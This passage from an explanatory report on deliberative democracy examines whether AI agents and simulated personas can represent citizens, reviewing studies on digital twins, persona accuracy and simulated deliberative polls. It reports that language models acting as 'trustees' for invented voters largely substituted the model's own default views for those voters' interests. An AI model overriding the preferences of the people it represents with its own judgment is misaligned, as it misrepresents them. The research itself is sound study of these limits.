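The index does not assess whether an outcome is right, and Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately exclude that judgement. If everybody believed the same misleading briefing, their preferences could still fit their beliefs perfectly. Researchers also choose the statements, so the index cannot reflect any consideration they leave out.

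A more serious difficulty is that people can close the gap by changing either their preferences or their reasons. Gita changed her preference to fit her reasons. She could instead have kept her preference for £1 and persuaded herself that fumes were harmless and night workers could look after themselves. If Hugo then agreed with her as little on considerations as he did on charges, the gap would be just as small. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity and undue influence from experts should not produce the pattern they measure. But the index records only the result of the reasoning, so researchers would need transcripts or interviews to see whether people fitted their preferences to their reasons or their reasons to their preferences.

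### Reasons to stay put

A debate can influence people even if it ends with the same vote it began with. Mackie (2006), in *Does democratic deliberation change minds?*, explains why. People's beliefs and desires support one another in a network, so an argument strong enough to change an isolated attitude may fail to change one that has other supports. The effects of persuasion are therefore typically "latent, indirect, delayed, or disguised".

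Suppose a member opposes a parking charge because she thinks the buses are unreliable, the city wastes money and drivers already pay too much. The discussion convinces her that she was wrong about the buses, but she still votes against the charge for her other two reasons. If the city later publishes accounts showing that the money was well spent, she may change her vote, and an observer would probably credit the accounts alone.

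The follow-up to America in One Room may have found a delayed effect. Participants knew no more about which party controlled each house of Congress at the end of the weekend than at the start, but ten months later they knew significantly more. Fishkin and colleagues infer that the event prompted them to keep learning.

Researchers could use Mackie's argument to excuse almost any failure to persuade as a hidden success. To keep the claim testable, they would have to ask participants about the beliefs behind their votes before and after the discussion, and predict which later events should change those votes. If neither the votes nor the beliefs behind them change, the simplest explanation is that the discussion had no effect.

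Sometimes deliberation shouldn't change people's minds. A member who has already heard the main arguments has little reason to change her view on hearing them again. New evidence can also support both sides about equally. The Irish assembly's close split on cannabis is no sign that either side weighed the evidence carelessly.

A count of changed votes doesn't distinguish members who considered opposing arguments and kept their view from members who were merely stubborn. People with strong party loyalties often search for flaws in unwelcome arguments and accept welcome ones without question. Evaluators can look for the difference by asking members, before and after deliberation, to state the best case against their own view. A member who still prefers a £1 charge and can say why, but can now also explain why a reasonable person would want £7, has gained something from the discussion.

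### Reopening a recommendation

Members can revise a recommendation fairly easily until the final vote, but an assembly can't reopen one after it has reported and disbanded. Whoever received the report, such as the Irish parliamentary committee, is then responsible for any revision, unless the organisers arranged otherwise in advance.

They could agree to recall the same members after a year or two. Those members know why they made their decision, but the follow-up to America in One Room suggests that many may have drifted back towards their original views and would need time to go over the evidence again. A new random panel would be a more independent check. It could examine the old reasons alongside the new evidence, and if it reached the same conclusion, the result would be less likely to depend on who was selected. A permanent assembly with changing members could do this routinely.

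Organisers also have to decide what should trigger a review. A fall in public support is a weak reason on its own, because the assembly was asked for a considered judgement, which might differ from everyday opinion. There is a much stronger reason for review when an assumption behind the recommendation no longer holds. For example, members might back a £5 parking charge because the city has promised a night bus. If the city then cancels the bus, the recommendation loses part of its justification, even if nobody has changed their mind. A later panel can notice this only if the report recorded the promise as a reason.

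## What would it take for an AI agent to represent a person?

Suppose Ana, the night cleaner who wants a low parking charge, has to work on the evening the group meets and sends an AI delegate to speak for her. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) requires, at a minimum, that the agent represent her preferences accurately enough before it can extend her participation. But people usually expect more than accuracy from a representative.

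### Pitkin's senses of representation

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several senses of "representation" in her 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. Four of them are relevant to Ana's agent.

| Sense | Meaning | What Ana's agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Someone gave the representative the right to act | Her consent to its taking part, on this question and with these powers |
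| Accountability | The representative has to answer for what it did | A record she can read, and a way to correct or dismiss the agent |
| Likeness | The representative resembles the person | Opinions and reasons like hers |
| Acting for | The representative advances the person's interests and responds to their wishes | Arguments and votes that serve her, even on points she did not foresee |

An agent can represent someone well in one sense and badly in another. A persona agent built from Ana's survey answers without her knowledge might resemble her closely even though she would not have authorised it. She might also authorise an agent by ticking a box and later find that it argued for £6.

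Accountability works differently for software than for politicians. An MP who wants to keep the seat has a reason to take voters' complaints seriously. Ana can switch her agent off, but that does not make the next one better. Improvements depend on the company that built the agent and the organisers who admitted it, so they have to be answerable too.

For Pitkin, political representation mainly means acting for people. Representatives need room to use their judgement, but they should not be persistently at odds with the wishes of the people they represent without a good explanation. People who accept this can still disagree widely about how much judgement to allow.

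### Instructions or judgement

Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who follows the constituents' instructions, from a trustee, who decides what would be best for them. An AI agent could play either role. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in his 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, when he said that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would be betraying them. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes the delegate role for AI. Every citizen would have an agent that reflects their opinions and values, reads each proposed law and votes according to their preferences.

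The two roles lead to different behaviour when a new argument appears. Suppose Gita's agent learns during the discussion that the charge would end at 10 p.m., not apply all night as she had assumed. An agent that follows instructions would keep arguing for £1, even though her reason for it no longer holds. An agent that uses judgement might infer from her concern about traffic fumes that she would now prefer £5. Gita did move to £5 when she heard this herself, but someone else with the same priorities might not have. Until she confirms the change, an evaluator should not count it as a change of opinion, because only her agent's position has changed.

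Gita could give conditional instructions, such as "£1 if it applies at night, up to £5 if it doesn't", but nobody can foresee every argument. The agent could also come back and ask her, which gives her the most control but uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. A reasonable compromise would let agents raise and question arguments freely but require them to get the person's confirmation before changing a vote.

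A person may also have no settled preference for the agent to predict. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that people's preferences depend on the context in which they decide. They want people both to recognise themselves in a representation of their views and to reflect on those views in light of competing values. An accurate agent can help Gita recognise herself in such a representation, but it cannot reflect on her views for her. Revel and Pénigaud therefore see AI-generated collective judgements as aids to self-discovery, and warn against using them to make binding decisions.

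In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how language models vote when given room for judgement. They had a model invent 100 American voters and asked four models to vote on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how much each voter would gain or lose from a policy in the short and long term, and voted for the better option.

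On contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave when it wasn't representing a voter. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for 57 per cent of voters when it acted as a delegate and 72 per cent as a trustee. For GPT-4o the figures were 63 and 83 per cent. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The trustees were supposed to vote for what was good for each voter, but they seem to have largely applied the model's default to everybody.

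The trustees also moved towards expert opinion on subjects where experts broadly agree, such as vaccination. This may not count in their favour, because the models' default views already matched expert opinion on all these subjects, so a drift towards those defaults would have produced the same result. The voters were invented, so none of them could say whether a trustee had served them well.

### Equal outcomes instead of equal words

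*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines a good representative. It starts with the obvious test of whether the agent would say what the person would say in every situation.

One way to test whether an agent represents a person is to check how closely its comments match what the person would write. Some researchers consider this test too strong, because much of what people say makes no difference to the result. If Ana would write "there's no bus after midnight" and her agent writes "buses stop at midnight", the group should reach the same decision. They also consider it too weak, because a decision takes several steps. A slightly different comment can change the next draft, which changes what everyone responds to, so an agent that stays close to the person at each step can still lead the group to a different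 decision. An exact copy would avoid this, but real agents are only approximate copies.

Jarrett and colleagues compare three kinds of equivalence between a group of people and the same group with agents in place of some or all of them:

- Same words: in every situation, the agents are exactly as likely as the people to say any given thing.
- Same effect at each step: however one values the situations that could come next, a single step of the procedure has the same expected value with the agents as with the people.
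- Same value at the end: over the whole procedure, each participant can expect an outcome of the same value with the agents as with the people.

Expected value here is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Agents that use the same words also have the same effect at each step, and agents that have the same effect at each step also give the same value at the end. The reverse need not be true. If some features of what people say, such as style, never affect the value of the outcome, agents can differ from people in those features and still give the same value at the end. Jarrett and colleagues choose this last standard. They measure how far a group with agents falls short of it as

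max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] ).

Here π\* is how the people would behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves with agents in it. τ is a decision procedure, ω is its outcome, and Q gives the value of that outcome to each participant. E takes the expected value, and L measures how far apart the expected values are under π\* and π̃. The maximum means that the agents are scored on the procedure and set of values where this difference is largest. Jarrett and colleagues call this score "representativity", although a lower number is better and zero is perfect.

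Suppose Ana gives a value of 8 out of 10 to a charge that ends at 10 p.m. and 2 to one that applies all night. If she attends, the group chooses the earlier end half the time, so her expected value is 5. An agent that uses different words but is equally persuasive also gets her 5, so the gap is zero. Another agent repeats her opening statement word for word but cannot answer the first objection, and the group chooses the earlier end only a fifth of the time. Her expected value is then 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, a gap of 1.8.

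The definition has some odd consequences. If a procedure ignores Ana, even a silent agent represents her perfectly in it. Taking the maximum over procedures prevents this only if her contribution matters in at least one of them. An agent that argued better than Ana and won her the exemption every time would score badly if L treats gains and losses alike, because its results would differ from hers, although Burke's trustee would consider it a success. An impostor who argued exactly as well as Ana would pass, because the definition does not cover authorisation or accountability.

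### Replacing critiques in British groups

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Habermas Machine study, covering 1,662 rounds with groups of three to five people in Britain. The agents replaced only the critiques of the machine's draft statement. Each agent received the person's own opinion on the question, the draft, and what that person had written about other questions.

The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write critiques like those of real participants. They tested the models on 330 rounds in which all the people and questions were new. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model generated a critique with the same point. The smaller one's critique only expressed agreement with the draft, and the larger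 model without fine-tuning generated one that expressed doubt about having a tax at all.

| What they compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | Probability the model gave to the person's real critique | Higher after fine-tuning |
| Critiques | How often a much larger model, acting as judge, rated the agent's critique above the person's own | Higher with fine-tuning and with the larger model |
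| Revised statements | Estimated change in how much the replaced people would agree | Clearly worse without fine-tuning; little or no loss with it |
| Revised statements | How often the judge rated the statement based on agents' critiques above the one based on real critiques | Similar for all agents when they replaced one person; the larger fine-tuned model was clearly best when they replaced everyone |

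The agents were hard to tell apart when they replaced one person because, according to Jarrett and colleagues, the machine tended to disregard critiques that were unlike the rest. So a poor agent did little damage to the outcome, but a real person with an unusual objection might not have affected it much either.

The result is encouraging for a narrow task. Each person had already written an opinion on the question, so the agents did not have to infer anyone's position. They also did not have to respond to other participants' arguments, because participants never saw what others in their group had written. A model estimated how much people would agree with the revised statements, and no participant checked an agent's critique. Jarrett and colleagues intend such agents for testing decision procedures in simulation, and say they do not advocate replacing people in real decisions.

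### How well models predict particular people

Representing a user is harder when they have not said anything about the question, because the agent has to predict their answer. Its predictions should be compared with two baselines. Predicting the majority answer for everyone shows how much an agent could get right without knowing anything about the individual. Asking people the same questions again shows how consistent their own answers are.

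*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides both baselines. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and did so again two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, for most of the predictions. The researchers gave the model information that excluded the questions it had to predict.

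| Prediction based on | Agreement with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Majority answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same information, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic profile was hardly better than the majority answer. Adding interviews and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the majority answer and people's own consistency, and fine-tuning closed almost four fifths. Researchers sometimes report accuracy as a share of people's own consistency, which would be 92 per cent for the interview and survey together. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the majority answer would score 75 per cent.

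Park and two colleagues have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They say the study's design and first analyses came before the company, but independent tests are especially valuable here.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, obtained much weaker results from digital twins, which are models of particular people. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. An accuracy of 1 would mean that a twin always gave the same answer as the person. Random answers scored 0.629, a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, a model given a demographic profile scored 0.746, and the twins scored 0.748. The average correlation between twins and people was only 0.20, and it tended to be lower on political subjects.

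The two studies used different models and measures, and their questions probably also differed in how close they were to information the models already had. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. But in games played for real money, predictions from interviews and surveys were no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. A proposal that first comes up during an assembly may be closer to the new studies than to the familiar survey questions.

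Language models can also do poorly on familiar surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on the General Social Survey and found that none predicted individuals' answers better than a simple lookup based on demographics. On the multi-country World Values Survey, the models did 14 to 22 percentage points worse than the lookup.

A model can even predict a group's average response well while predicting almost nothing about how its members differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 experiments in which people and their digital twins had seen one of two versions of a task. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people's answers, the average effect was 0.94 in the twins, fairly close to the 0.76 in people. But the correlation between people's answers and those of their own twins, after allowing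 for the version they saw, was 0.003. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people who saw the same version would have left the average effect unchanged. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028.

### Accurate agents, wrong result

Agents can also get the majority view of a group wrong while representing most of its members correctly. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people favour a proposal, and all 1,000 send agents to vote on it. If the agents vote the wrong way for 10 per cent of the supporters and 5 per cent of the opponents, the proposal gets 492 votes and falls short of a majority.

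| Person's view | Agent votes for | Agent votes against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 468 | 52 | 520 |
| Against | 24 | 456 | 480 |
| Total | 492 | 508 | 1,000 |

The agents are right about 924 of the 1,000 people, or 92.4 per cent. That is higher than the rate at which people in the study by Park and colleagues gave the same answers two weeks later, though the questions in that study often had more than two possible answers. Despite this accuracy, the proposal fails by 16 votes when it should have passed by 40.

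Less accurate agents could have produced the right result. If they had misstated the views of 52 people on each side, their accuracy would have been only 89.6 per cent, but the errors would have cancelled out, leaving the count at 520 to 480. Agents would still have voted against the wishes of those 104 people, so a correct total does not prove that the agents represented everyone well.

### What to measure besides accuracy

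The example is a reason to report errors separately for each group, including the people on each side of the question. If the agents had misstated the views of 10 per cent of the people on each side, they would have reported 516 in favour. Equal error rates shrink the majority but don't reverse it unless the agents are wrong at least half the time. Organisers could estimate the rates by asking a random sample of users how they would vote themselves. They would need several hundred people on each side, because with only 100, a gap of five points between the two error rates could easily be due to chance.

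Agents' accuracy can also vary between demographic groups. Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. Park and colleagues found that fuller information reduced these gaps to less than three percentage points, no more than the differences in how consistently the groups answered. Fuller information is therefore worth collecting, but organisers should still check accuracy for each group, because their agents may know much less about people than Park's did.

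The organisers can also use a sample of real answers to correct the total. But as Wang and colleagues point out, this correction can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack. The organisers might publish the right count while Ana's agent was still arguing for the wrong charge.

Agents should also preserve the variety of people's views. Suppose five people want charges of £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5, and all five agents say £3. The agents get the group's average right and are wrong about each person by only £1.20 on average, but they have no disagreement to deliberate about. A check for justified representation would find no group left out, because the differences were lost before any views were selected. Agents often reduce variety in this way. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

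*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) recommends checking variation within groups as well as differences between them. If a simulation showed all conservative residents preferring paper forms, for example, a city might cut its digital outreach to them because of a stereotype. Random answers also vary, so an evaluator also has to check that each agent with an unusual opinion represents a person who holds it.

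Finally, an agent should abstain when it knows too little. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use a simple formula to model what happens otherwise:

agent's expected position = λ × person's position + (1 − λ) × model's default.

λ runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the person reveals more. If Ana wants £1, the model's default is £5 and λ is 0.25, her agent will on average ask for £4. The formula is an assumption, but some evidence points the same way. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, had three models predict missing answers in two surveys about new kinds of vehicle. The fewer of a person's other answers the models had, the worse they did. In one survey they ended up no better than a method that relied on the person's answer to the most similar question.

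If the agents had abstained in the 76 cases they got wrong, the vote on the proposal would have been 468 to 456, with 76 abstentions. The organisers would have seen that the abstentions outnumbered the margin of 12, and could have asked those 76 people directly. Real agents could not identify their own errors so precisely, and a model's stated confidence is not necessarily reliable. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, the models gave people's real answers a lower probability than the demographic lookup did. Organisers would have to test whether agents are wrong more often when they report being unsure.

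Abstention can also leave out the people who most need an agent. Someone with little time tells the agent less, so it abstains more often. People with unusual views also have more to explain. In Chen and colleagues' model, a person whose preference is close to the default has no reason to reveal anything, while someone further away has to put in more effort to be represented. Short interviews might reduce this burden. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. A 25-minute interview might do worse than a fifth of a two-hour one, because people may need time to open up, but it would be much easier for people with little time to complete.

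## Can simulated citizens stand in for a deliberating public?

Unlike Ana's AI delegate, a persona agent has no user who authorised it or can correct it. A model may answer as "a 52-year-old night cleaner who rents a flat in the north of the city". This woman may not exist, or she may be a real person who agreed only to answer a survey. The agent can still represent people by likeness, in Pitkin's terms, but researchers usually judge likeness for a group of agents rather than for each one.

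A simulated assembly would be cheap, and organisers could rerun it with a different briefing or question. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, set two conditions for using one to represent a public. The agents' opinions must vary between groups as the population's do, and the agents' discussion must affect their conclusions. The team tested both conditions, then compared simulated deliberation with a real deliberative poll.

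### Eight questions for 640 personas

The researchers used 640 ready-made Korean personas, each with a short life story, and balanced them by sex, age, education and region. A language model, GPT-6-sol, answered eight policy questions as each persona. The questions came from two national surveys, with 3,008 and 2,800 respondents.

| Position | People in favour | Personas in favour |
|---|---|---|
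| Put the environment before economic growth | 68% | 90% |
| Use stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% |
| Prepare for floods and heat before expanding renewables | 70% | 97% |
| Support renewable energy over recycling technology | 51% | 12% |
| Promote flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 61% | 100% |
| Expand childcare over improving the curriculum | 58% | 79% |
| Give families tax benefits over cash | 56% | 11% |
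| Loosen income limits on housing loans over giving families more priority for new homes | 53% | 98% |

The average gap between people and personas was 31 points per question, and 29 points when Jang and colleagues compared them within groups such as men, graduates or people over 60. Choosing each persona's answer by coin toss would have missed by only about 9 points on average, because the public was fairly evenly split on most of these questions.

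The personas also failed to show which groups favoured a position more. In 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, they matched the direction of the human difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. For example, people aged 60 and over were slightly more likely than those under 30 to favour stronger environmental penalties, but the older personas were less likely than the younger ones to favour them.

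The personas also disagreed too little within groups. With the surveys' original lists of options, two people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 4 to 8 per cent of the time, while two personas matched on the same traits did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time.

These results don't seem to depend on one model or one way of asking. Five other models had average gaps of 23 to 31 points, and using the original questionnaire did not close the gap. Describing the personas with four demographic facts reduced GPT-6-sol's gap from 41 points to 30, but adding the life stories left it at 31. The stories described invented people, so they contained no evidence of what any real person thought, unlike the two-hour interviews that improved predictions about individuals.

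### Changing sides without hearing anyone

To test the second condition, Jang and colleagues put the personas in groups of six, usually with three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent which side it was on. Across the six models, 41 to 50 per cent of agents ended on a different side from the one they started on.

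The researchers then ran the same groups as sealed monologues, in which each agent saw only its own earlier speeches. This works like a control group that gets everything except the discussion. If agents were changing sides because others persuaded them, removing the others should have removed most of the movement. But 39 to 44 per cent still changed sides, and the groups finished in nearly the same place. These are results for GPT-6-sol on four of the seven questions it debated:

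| Question | Agents in favour at the start | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger environmental penalties | 3 of 6 | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Renewable energy technology | 3 of 6 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare | 3 of 6 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Housing loans | 3 of 6 | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per group. The changes in view are therefore not evidence of persuasion, because most of them also happen in monologues, where no other agent is arguing. The agents may still have influenced one another, since group by group, debates differed from monologues slightly more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. For GPT-6-sol, this excess was about a third of an agent. Its largest difference was on environmental penalties, the only question on which its personas had been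 fairly evenly divided.

A group's starting opinions also had surprisingly little effect on where it ended up. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol groups finished close together whether they began unanimously for one side, unanimously for the other or evenly split. Groups of another model, GPT-6-luna, that began unanimously for improving the curriculum all ended unanimously for childcare. Sunstein would expect discussion to make a group of like-minded people surer of their view, and it would be very odd for it to convert them all to the opposite one.

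A single line in the instructions could stop most agents from changing sides. When the researchers reminded agents at the start which side they were on, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from 48 per cent to zero. In the other models, it fell from 40–49 per cent to 1–15 per cent. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore largely decide how open-minded the simulated public appears.

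### Good speeches in groups where nobody moved

Readers of the transcripts could easily miss this problem. Jang and colleagues compared ordinary debates with debates in which agents first had to state or argue for their starting side. Two language models scored the speeches on parts of the Discourse Quality Index, which rates the reasons and respect in each speech, and on reciprocity, which is whether a speech responds to an earlier point.

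| Measure | 47% of agents changed sides | No agent changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Justification (0 to 3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Appeal to the common good (0 to 2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0 to 2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Reciprocity (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Agents who gave reasons for both sides | 61% | 86% |

Groups in which agents changed their positions did not score higher than groups in which none did. If anything, they scored lower, perhaps because an agent that concedes a point but then keeps its position earns full marks for respect. Sealed monologues also scored at least as well as debates on justification, common good and respect.

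The small differences in the table mean little, because two human coders who scored a sample of the speeches agreed only weakly on justification and the common good. They agreed much more closely on respect, where the gap is large. The index can't show who was persuaded, whether the speakers are humans or agents. Evaluators can at least ask people what changed their minds, but an agent's answer to that question would be more generated text.

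### The Shin-Kori poll

South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had promised in his campaign to halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In 2017 his government suspended the work and put the question to a deliberative poll. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, reports that organisers invited 500 people, of whom 478 came to the orientation in September and 471 voted. Participants received a 70-page sourcebook, with a chapter by the main stakeholders on each side, and met for a final session from 13 to 15 October.

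The panel voted by 59.5 to 40.5 per cent to resume construction. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* quotes Moon asking those who had supported his pledge to respect the recommendation. But just over half of the panel's members still wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, according to Associated Press' *South Koreans recommend gov't complete 2 nuclear reactors* (2017).

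Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real records of the poll's first survey. They chose records that matched the panel's initial opinions, sex and age, and gave each agent the age, sex, province, occupation and party in its record. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and debated in groups of six. The table shows support for resuming among those who chose a side.

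| | First survey | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

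All six models ended with a majority for halting, although GPT-4.1-mini's was very narrow. A government relying on any of them would have received the opposite of the real panel's advice.

The real panel's figures, which barely change, leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8 per cent of the panel to 3.3 per cent. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 per cent. So roughly a third of the panel went from undecided to holding a view, mostly in favour of resuming. When agents were given an undecided option, the share that chose it at the start ranged from 11 to 67 per cent depending on the model, so the simulations did not reliably reproduce the panel's initial indecision either.

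The commission's head said that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). Jang and colleagues could not check whether individual agents changed as their real counterparts did, because the committee had released individual records only for the first survey.

The agents were fairly good at ranking groups by their level of support. Where two groups in the real survey differed by more than five points, the models put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. They did much better here than on the eight policy questions, possibly because these profiles included the person's party. But their estimates of the groups' actual levels of support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

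### Whose argument it was

In a further test, the researchers showed each agent a statement arguing against its current side and varied only the label naming the statement's source. With no label, 74.5 per cent of GPT-6-sol agents switched sides. When the label attributed the statement to an expert, 33.5 per cent switched, and when it attributed the statement to another participant, 18.1 per cent switched. When the label identified the statement as the agent's own previous speech, 92.6 per cent switched.

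In all six models, fewer agents switched when the argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. This is a serious weakness in a simulation of people learning from one another. People may also trust experts more than strangers, but the researchers did not run the same test on people, so the figures don't measure how far the agents differ from a real panel. The result for the agents' own speeches is harder to defend, because it suggests that they mostly keep their answers consistent with whatever text carries their name.

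### What a better simulation might change

The real members had three days with experts, moderators and question sessions, while the agents had three short turns each and profiles with only five facts. The researchers wrote the summaries themselves and nobody gave them to people, so the wording of the summaries may explain part of the early shift towards halting. The models ran with their reasoning features turned off. Richer profiles and longer discussions might well produce better results, but anyone building such a simulation would still need to run the sealed monologue to show that the agents influence one another.

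Past polls are also an imperfect test, because models' training data may include reports about them. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the Shin-Kori panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers therefore repeated the simulation with an invented plant name. No model came more than two points closer to the real panel, and GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45.0 to 18.7 per cent. If memory of the real case had raised the original figure, that result overstated the model's ability to simulate the panel.

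In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) found different failures in a test based on America in One Room. They built 526 personas from its participants' demographic details and had language models answer as them before and after reading a briefing. On statements about the opposing party, scored from 0 to 10, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile, DeepSeek V3's hardly changed, and those of three other models became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile.

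This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the real participants spent a long weekend talking to each other and the personas only read. But people in earlier deliberative polls who only received information changed their views little or not at all, so a fairer comparison could make most of the models look worse. DeepSeek V3's lack of change might then be the closest match to how people respond.

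As a control, Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefing with Wikipedia articles on irrelevant topics such as gardening, chess and the history of pasta. After reading these, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became 0.75 points less hostile to their opponents, more than three times the change that a weekend of deliberation produced in people. Wali and Tayyab stress that the articles removed GPT-5.1's hostile reaction, which they take as a sign that political content triggers a partisan stereotype. But the result also shows that a before-and-after change in these personas may have nothing to do with the arguments they read.

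### Uses that do not require a miniature public

Simulation is easier to defend when nobody treats the result as public opinion. Jang and colleagues suggest using it to find arguments. In their debates, the average agent gave about two distinct reasons in its first speech and about four by the end, and three quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides. Suppose the organisers of the parking assembly ran a simulation before writing their briefing, and an agent mentioned night workers. They could check the bus timetable and include the point, whether or not the agent resembled any real cleaner.

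The danger is that a simulation will leave out real concerns. Jang and colleagues could not tell how many their agents had missed, because they had survey data on people's opinions but no equivalent record of their arguments. Agents that agree too much with one another may also produce many versions of the same few points. Organisers should use a simulated list to supplement interviews and public submissions. If they skipped those because they had the list, Ana's problem might never come up.

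Trainee facilitators could also practise on simulated participants. A trainee could interrupt a heated exchange, see the result, then try a different approach to the same exchange. A real group would not tolerate this for long. The practice is useful if it makes trainees better at working with people, even if the opinions are invented. However, agents that speak in tidy paragraphs and wait their turn may be poor preparation for meetings where several people talk at once.

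Organisers may also want to test a design in simulation before using it. This can reveal whether a speaking queue crashes or whether a counting rule copes with forty similar options. It is much less suited to finding out whether people would listen to a minority more under unanimity than under majority rule. Agents that reach the same final views with or without other participants can hardly show which way of bringing participants together works best.

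### Lawmakers with a public record

The dissertation *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* instead uses agents that represent 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. No lawmaker authorised these agents, but the agents draw on votes and speeches from public office, for which the lawmakers are accountable. Each agent uses a searchable record of one lawmaker's activity from 2003 to 2023. Its position on a new project is tied to the lawmaker's recorded vote and stays fixed, and the agent itself never votes.

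The deliberation changes only a joint statement for the party. A mediating model drafts four versions of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and every agent explains what each version gets right, leaves out or distorts. The best-rated version and the comments on it carry over to the next round, for five rounds in total. To measure how well a statement represents the party, the study sorts lawmakers into factions by their voting records. A faction counts as covered if its agents give the statement an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5.

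The study compared these statements with party press releases on 12 projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The first column shows results for agents that consult the older records, and the second for a model that instead reads the lawmakers' speeches on the project.

| Party | Projects where the generated statement covered more factions | Same comparison, judged from speeches |
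|---|---|---|
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

These results are less impressive than they look. The mediator revised each statement to satisfy the same agents that later judged it, while the parties wrote their press releases without seeing the agents' comments. Press releases also serve to persuade voters and present a united party. The agents were also more reliable judges for some parties than for others. For the Social Democrats, their ratings of press releases had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings based on speeches, but for The Centre, one of the parties with the best results, the correlation was only 0.25.

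No lawmaker rated any of the statements, though it would be easy to ask them to, since they are few and used to giving their opinions. The approach still avoids the main weakness of the Korean simulations, because it is not meant to predict how anyone would change their mind. Readers can also trace an agent's claims back to particular votes and speeches. A broad statement may hide disagreements among a party's representatives that voters would want to know about, so the dissertation recommends that future versions report them.

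### Matching the check to the use

| Use | What has to be true | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments | The list adds relevant points and misses few important ones | Compare it with arguments from interviews or a real assembly |
| Training facilitators | Practice with agents helps with people | Compare trainees' work at real tables with that of facilitators who did not use the simulation |
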